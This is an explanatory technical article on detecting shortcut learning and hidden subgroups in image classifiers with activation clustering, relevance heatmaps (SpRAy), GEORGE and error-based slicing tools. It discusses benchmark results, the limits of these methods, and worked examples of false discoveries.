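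The way a model uses its activations can also differ from the way they cluster. For example, k-means with k = 4 can divide a layer's activations into red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Later layers may use colour and shape separately, without using "red square" as a category, or they may treat each combination as a unit. That layer's activations alone don't show which description is right.

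Clustering and PCA can also miss a direction that the network uses. For example, ten units might together approximate the square of a number, with the next layer using only one weighted sum of their outputs. Clustering or PCA on the ten activations may not find that sum, because only the next layer's weights distinguish it from other weighted sums, and neither method uses those weights.

Defenders of activation analysis accept most of these examples but think the conclusion is too pessimistic. A layer's activations contain everything the later layers need to produce the output (unless connections bypass the layer), so they are a reasonable place to look for candidate features. Interventions can then rule out candidates that have no effect. Knowing that a model represents red squares may also be useful, even if the model processes colour and shape separately.

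The sceptics answer that the last two points support much of their case. If a researcher needs the later layers to decide which features are real, the activations alone were not enough. An intervention also can't easily distinguish the feature the model uses from a similar one. If the output depends linearly on one direction, moving the activations the same distance along another direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the first, produces 90% of the effect.

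The sceptics argue convincingly that a cluster plot doesn't show whether a model uses the groups in it. This is a weaker objection to claims about training data, because researchers can test those by retraining the model, without knowing how it uses the groups. If the difference between hospitals comes straight from the pixels, it should appear in networks trained with and without images from the second hospital, so removing those images and retraining would have little or no effect on it.

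To test claims that a model uses the difference between two clusters, one suggestion is to study gradients along with activations. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations shows which small changes would affect the output. In the example with ten units, it points along the one weighted sum that the next layer uses. If the direction between two clusters is nearly perpendicular to the gradient for most images, small changes along that direction have little effect on the output. But the gradient can miss a backup pathway. If the output is the larger of two drain signals, 1.0 and 0.9, its gradient with respect to the smaller one is zero, even though the output would be 0.9 without the larger signal.

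## How often clustering finds structure known to be in the data

The best evidence for clustering comes from cases where it exposed a shortcut that researchers then confirmed by other means. Benchmarks with hidden groups show how often clustering succeeds when researchers know the answer in advance.

### The tag on the horse photographs

In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) and used it to show that an image classifier recognised some horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. SpRAy clusters heatmaps instead of activations. A heatmap gives each pixel a relevance, which is its share of the model's output. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the usual way of computing it. Starting from the output, the procedure divides the relevance $R$ of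 each unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_j$:

$$R_j=\frac{z_j}{\sum_{j'}z_{j'}}\,R$$

If a unit has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contribute 6 and 2, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. Repeating this layer by layer divides the whole output among the pixels. SpRAy then has three steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image.
2. Group the heatmaps with spectral clustering, or draw the eigenvectors it computes with t-SNE.
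3. Look at the heatmaps in each group to see what the model relied on.

Clustering heatmaps can find a group that clustering activations misses. Suppose four photographs have the activations (1, 10), (1, −10), (0, 10) and (0, −10), where the first number is 1 if the photograph has a tag and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the brightness of the sky. K-means with k = 2 separates bright skies from dark ones. If the model's output is five times the first number and ignores the second, the contributions to the output are (5, 0), (5, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), and k-means separates the photographs with a tag from those without.

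Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing photographs. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made it label the picture "horse". The edits show that the classifier used the tag, and would do so even if the clusters had been arbitrary. Retraining without the tagged photographs would directly test whether they caused the classifier to rely on the tag.

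### Chest drains and skin patches

The chest drains that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 were confirmed in a different way. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model was substantially worse at recognising a collapsed lung in X-rays without a drain. That comparison needs only the model's answers and a record of which X-rays show drains, so it does not depend on the clusters. It is weaker evidence than the test on the horses, though, because patients without a drain may also have smaller collapses that are harder to see.

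Sohoni and colleagues found something similar in photographs of skin lesions. They trained a network to tell benign lesions from malignant ones and clustered the activations of the benign images. The clusters separated images with a brightly coloured patch from those without one. In 70% of training runs, the images without a patch split into further clusters. In one of these, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster.

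The biopsy records came from the dataset's metadata and played no part in training, so they are good evidence that the cluster was not arbitrary. The cluster also mattered in practice. The chance that the network ranked a random malignant image above a random benign one was 0.957 overall, but 0.922 for benign images without a patch and 0.875 for those that had needed a biopsy. A hospital that set its decision threshold from the overall figure would overestimate how well the network handles the difficult cases.

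None of this shows that particular training images produced the biopsy cluster, because almost any good network might separate lesions that doctors can't diagnose by eye.

### GEORGE and hidden groups with known labels

The skin lesions were one of four tests of GEORGE, Sohoni and colleagues' method for finding hidden groups within labelled classes. GEORGE trains a network on the broad labels and takes the activations of its second-to-last layer. It usually reduces them with UMAP (to two dimensions in these tests), then fits Gaussian mixtures with k from 2 to 10 to each class, choosing k by silhouette score.

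Standard k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. GEORGE therefore splits each cluster into five and keeps a piece if it has enough images and a higher silhouette score than those images had before the split. Sohoni and colleagues warn that setting k too high produces spurious clusters, which make the network's worst-group performance look worse than it is.

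For each hidden group, they looked for the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that lies in the cluster. The table gives the share of training runs in which some cluster exceeded both values.

| Hidden group | Share of its class | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 8s among digits 5 to 9 | 1.2% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
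| Water birds on land | 5% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 48% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Blond men among blond people | 6% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

The cluster has high recall for blond men, but most of its members are women. Out of 1,000 blond people, it would contain 53 of the 60 men and about 320 women, so a researcher would probably not guess that it had anything to do with gender.

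The clusters of birds and blond people also came from a single number per image instead of a UMAP embedding. This number is the activation's position along the direction that crosses the network's decision boundary, so it measures how clearly the network got the image right. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering images by this number amounts to picking out those that the network got wrong or nearly wrong.

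Errors can reveal a hidden group because a network's answers depend only on its activations. If a network classifies 95% of blond women correctly but only 40% of blond men, the activations must differ between the two groups. Separating the images the network got right from those it got wrong puts 60% of the men, but only 5% of the women, among the misclassified images. But this argument applies only to groups on which the network performs differently. It also doesn't require a gap between the groups' activations, so it supports GEORGE more as a way to find errors than as a way to find natural clusters.

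For blond men, clustering the activations of another network, BiT, worked much better. BiT had been trained on a very large collection of images, and k-means on its activations produced a cluster with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.68. Among 1,000 blond people, that cluster would contain about 44 people, 41 of them men. When Sohoni and colleagues retrained the classifier to do well on its worst cluster, accuracy on the worst true group rose from 40.3% to 53.7% with GEORGE's own clusters and to 87.3% with BiT's. With the true labels, it reached 89.3%.

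BiT's success is weak evidence about what the original classifier had learned, since the clusters group BiT's activations. BiT did worse on the other three datasets, and the handwritten 8s never formed their own cluster in its activations. The silhouette score did not help in choosing between the networks, because it was lower for BiT on every dataset, including the one where BiT's clusters were far better.

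These results show how often GEORGE recovers a known group, but not how many of its other clusters are false. The researchers picked the best-matching cluster using the true labels, which nobody has when searching for an unknown group. The other clusters can't all be counted as false, because some are real groups that had no label. In 60% of runs on handwritten digits, GEORGE divided the 7s into two styles, and one of the small clusters it often found consisted largely of 7s with a bar through the stem.

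### Clusters built from a model's errors

Two later tools also use a model's mistakes to find groups. Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) clusters activations from a network trained on images and captions, together with each image's label and the classifier's prediction. Like BiT, this network may separate images that the classifier treats alike. PlaneSpot (Plumb et al., 2023) clusters a two-dimensional projection of the classifier's activations, together with the classifier's confidence, so its clusters can reflect any false gap in the projection.

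Because both tools use the predictions to form groups, a high error rate within a group is weak evidence of a problem. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of all photographs and 90% of the 1,000 that show snow. A tool puts 50 of the 100 misclassified snow photographs in a group with ten correctly classified ones. Accuracy in the group is 17%, and every photograph shows snow, so a reader may conclude that the classifier fails on snow. Testing it on new snow photographs would show an accuracy of about 90%.

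In practice, people have to draw correct conclusions from such groups, and Johnson and colleagues tested in 2023 whether they do. The researchers showed participants groups from Domino and PlaneSpot and asked where an object detector performed badly. The tools gave some benefit over a naive baseline, but participants had difficulty turning the groups into hypotheses. A benchmark that only measures overlap with a hidden group does not test whether people can do this.

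### SpRAy with ten hidden images

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under much harder conditions than the horse photographs. They trained small ResNets on five kinds of image, each with a shortcut:

- Squares: drawings in which the brightness of a small square sets the label and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- Smiling: faces with a watermark that is usually bolder when the person is smiling.
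- Blond: faces in which gender goes with hair colour.
- Camelyon17: tissue samples from two hospitals whose images have different colour casts.
- Follicles: ovarian follicles whose size naturally goes with their stage of growth.

For each of the first four shortcuts, Delzer and Bender made two datasets of 1,000 images. In the balanced version, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images of each class, which left ten exceptions per class. In the one-sided version, one class had ten exceptions, and the shortcut agreed with the label in half the images of the other. The eight datasets contain 12 rare groups in total. The table shows what SpRAy found, with counts calculated from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

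| Dataset and class | Images in SpRAy's group | Rare images among them (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, balanced, dark | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, balanced, bright | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, one-sided, bright | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, balanced, not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, balanced, smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, balanced, tumour | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, one-sided, tumour | 11 | 9 |

SpRAy gave no usable result for the other five: the healthy class of balanced Camelyon17, one-sided Smiling and all three groups in Blond. (The text of the study says that balanced Smiling failed, but its tables give results for that version and none for the one-sided one.)

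Rarity can't be the only reason for the failures. In one-sided Camelyon17, SpRAy found nine of the ten rare tumour images. But in the healthy class, where the two hospitals were equally common, its labels were right for only about 67% of the images, compared with about half for random labels. Delzer and Bender attribute the poor results mainly to complex or subtle shortcuts combined with very small groups. Gender, for example, shows in many features of a face, and ten men may have too little in common to form a group.

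Even the successes depended on human judgement, because Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps after trying many layers and settings. K-means, agglomerative clustering and HDBSCAN almost never gave usable groups, and DBSCAN did only occasionally. UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but often broke the common group into pieces, which would mislead anyone who didn't know how many groups to expect. An intermediate layer worked best for Squares, while the other successes usually came from the last or second-to-last layer considered.

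Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce their results. Finding seven rare groups out of 12 is therefore closer to an upper limit for SpRAy in their setting than to what it would be expected to find in a blind search.

SpRAy also found groups that nobody had planted. In Camelyon17, it grouped a few images from the same class that had a black bar across them, and in Blond it often grouped faces by background colour. The benchmark counts these as failures, but the networks may have used both features. Painting over the bar or changing the background would test that.

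### What happens when group labels are missing or wrong

Many methods for removing a shortcut need to know which images are the exceptions. Delzer and Bender compared five methods, four of which need such labels:

- DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups with the largest errors.
- P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the activations.
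- RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction.
- CFKD, which needs no group labels, alters images until the network changes its answer and asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too.

The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for true labels and the second is for SpRAy's labels.

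| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, balanced | 51.1 | 52.1, 52.1 | 61.3, 64.2 | 78.6, 76.1 | 79.6, 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, balanced | 51.3 | 57.5, 54.0 | 56.3, 59.6 | 65.9, 64.6 | 68.7, 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8, 77.5 | 81.0, 77.0 | 81.5, 76.5 | 75.1, 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7, 76.1 | 79.2, 73.5 | 76.6, 78.3 | 79.8, 68.8 | 83.9 |

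On Follicles, RR-ClArC improved the network with true labels but made it worse with SpRAy's labels. DFR barely helped on Squares with either set of labels, probably because the network had already memorised the few exceptions it was retrained on. On balanced Blond, where SpRAy found nothing usable, the four label-based methods raised the score from 72.7 to at most 74.5 even with true labels. CFKD reached 79.1 there but made no difference on one-sided Camelyon17. CFKD's teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so its results depend on such an expert being available.

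Small differences in the table mean little. SpRAy's labels for Squares were nearly perfect, yet RR-ClArC scored 7 points higher with them than with the true labels. Delzer and Bender attribute this to choosing settings with only two validation images from each rare group. A network that is right half the time on a rare group has a 25% chance of getting both images right. If 20 such networks have independent results, the chance that at least one gets both right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%.

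### Starting from a few known examples

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) combines automatic searches with expert review to reduce the dependence on labels. The researchers first search for unusual images or unusual features in a network, and experts judge whether these are artifacts in the data, such as a ruler or a band-aid in a photograph of a skin lesion. From a few confirmed examples, the researchers estimate a direction in the activations that represents the artifact, and they score every image by its activation's value along that direction. Experts check the highest-scoring images and correct the labels, and the researchers estimate the direction again.

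This approach turns a vague cluster into a labelled group that researchers can test. It also saves work if, for example, the 100 highest-scoring images out of 10,000 include 40 of the 50 with a band-aid, because an expert can then find those 40 by checking 1% of the collection. Pahde and colleagues report finding and reducing natural and planted shortcuts on four medical datasets, with convolutional networks and vision transformers.

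However, the ranking can only find more images that resemble the starting examples, so someone still has to recognise the first few. Pahde and colleagues point out that methods for finding directions without labels also need human judgement. An expert has to inspect the directions to decide which one, if any, represents the artifact.

### Planted shortcuts and unknown ones

A success rate measured on known shortcuts probably overstates how well the same method finds unknown ones. Researchers need shortcuts they can label, so they tend to choose features that people recognise easily. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, observe that most work on detecting shortcuts after training uses datasets with such features, and that many of the resulting methods are largely inapplicable elsewhere. A less recognisable shortcut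 might be a difference between two scanners that slightly affects every pixel. Even if a method clustered the images by scanner, a person might see nothing in common within a cluster and dismiss it.

Kang and colleagues look for shortcuts without clustering. They remove one patch at a time from an image and measure how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls. If patches outside the box around the object matter more than those inside it, they take this as a sign of a shortcut. The test can flag a watermark in the background that nobody had thought to look for. But it requires the boxes, and it would miss a shortcut inside them, such as a chest drain if the box encloses the whole chest.

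Planted shortcuts are also often unusually strong. In Delzer and Bender's balanced datasets, the shortcut gave the right label 98% of the time, so a network could reach high accuracy by relying on it. A natural shortcut that is right 60% of the time may affect the activations much less and still harm some patients. However, how visible a shortcut is doesn't always determine how hard it is to detect. Delzer and Bender expected SpRAy to handle their watermarks well because the original study had used a similar example, but it struggled when the watermark varied gradually in opacity instead of being simply present or absent.

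Benchmarks usually contain at least one hidden group, but a researcher studying a new network doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Suppose a tool finds a hidden shortcut in 80% of the networks that have one. A researcher applies it to 100 networks, 20 of which have a shortcut, and it returns ten clusters for each network. Sixteen of the 1,000 clusters then correspond to a shortcut. If the researcher recognises all 16 but also mistakes 5% of the other clusters for shortcuts, there are about 49 false discoveries, and only about a quarter of the reported shortcuts are real.
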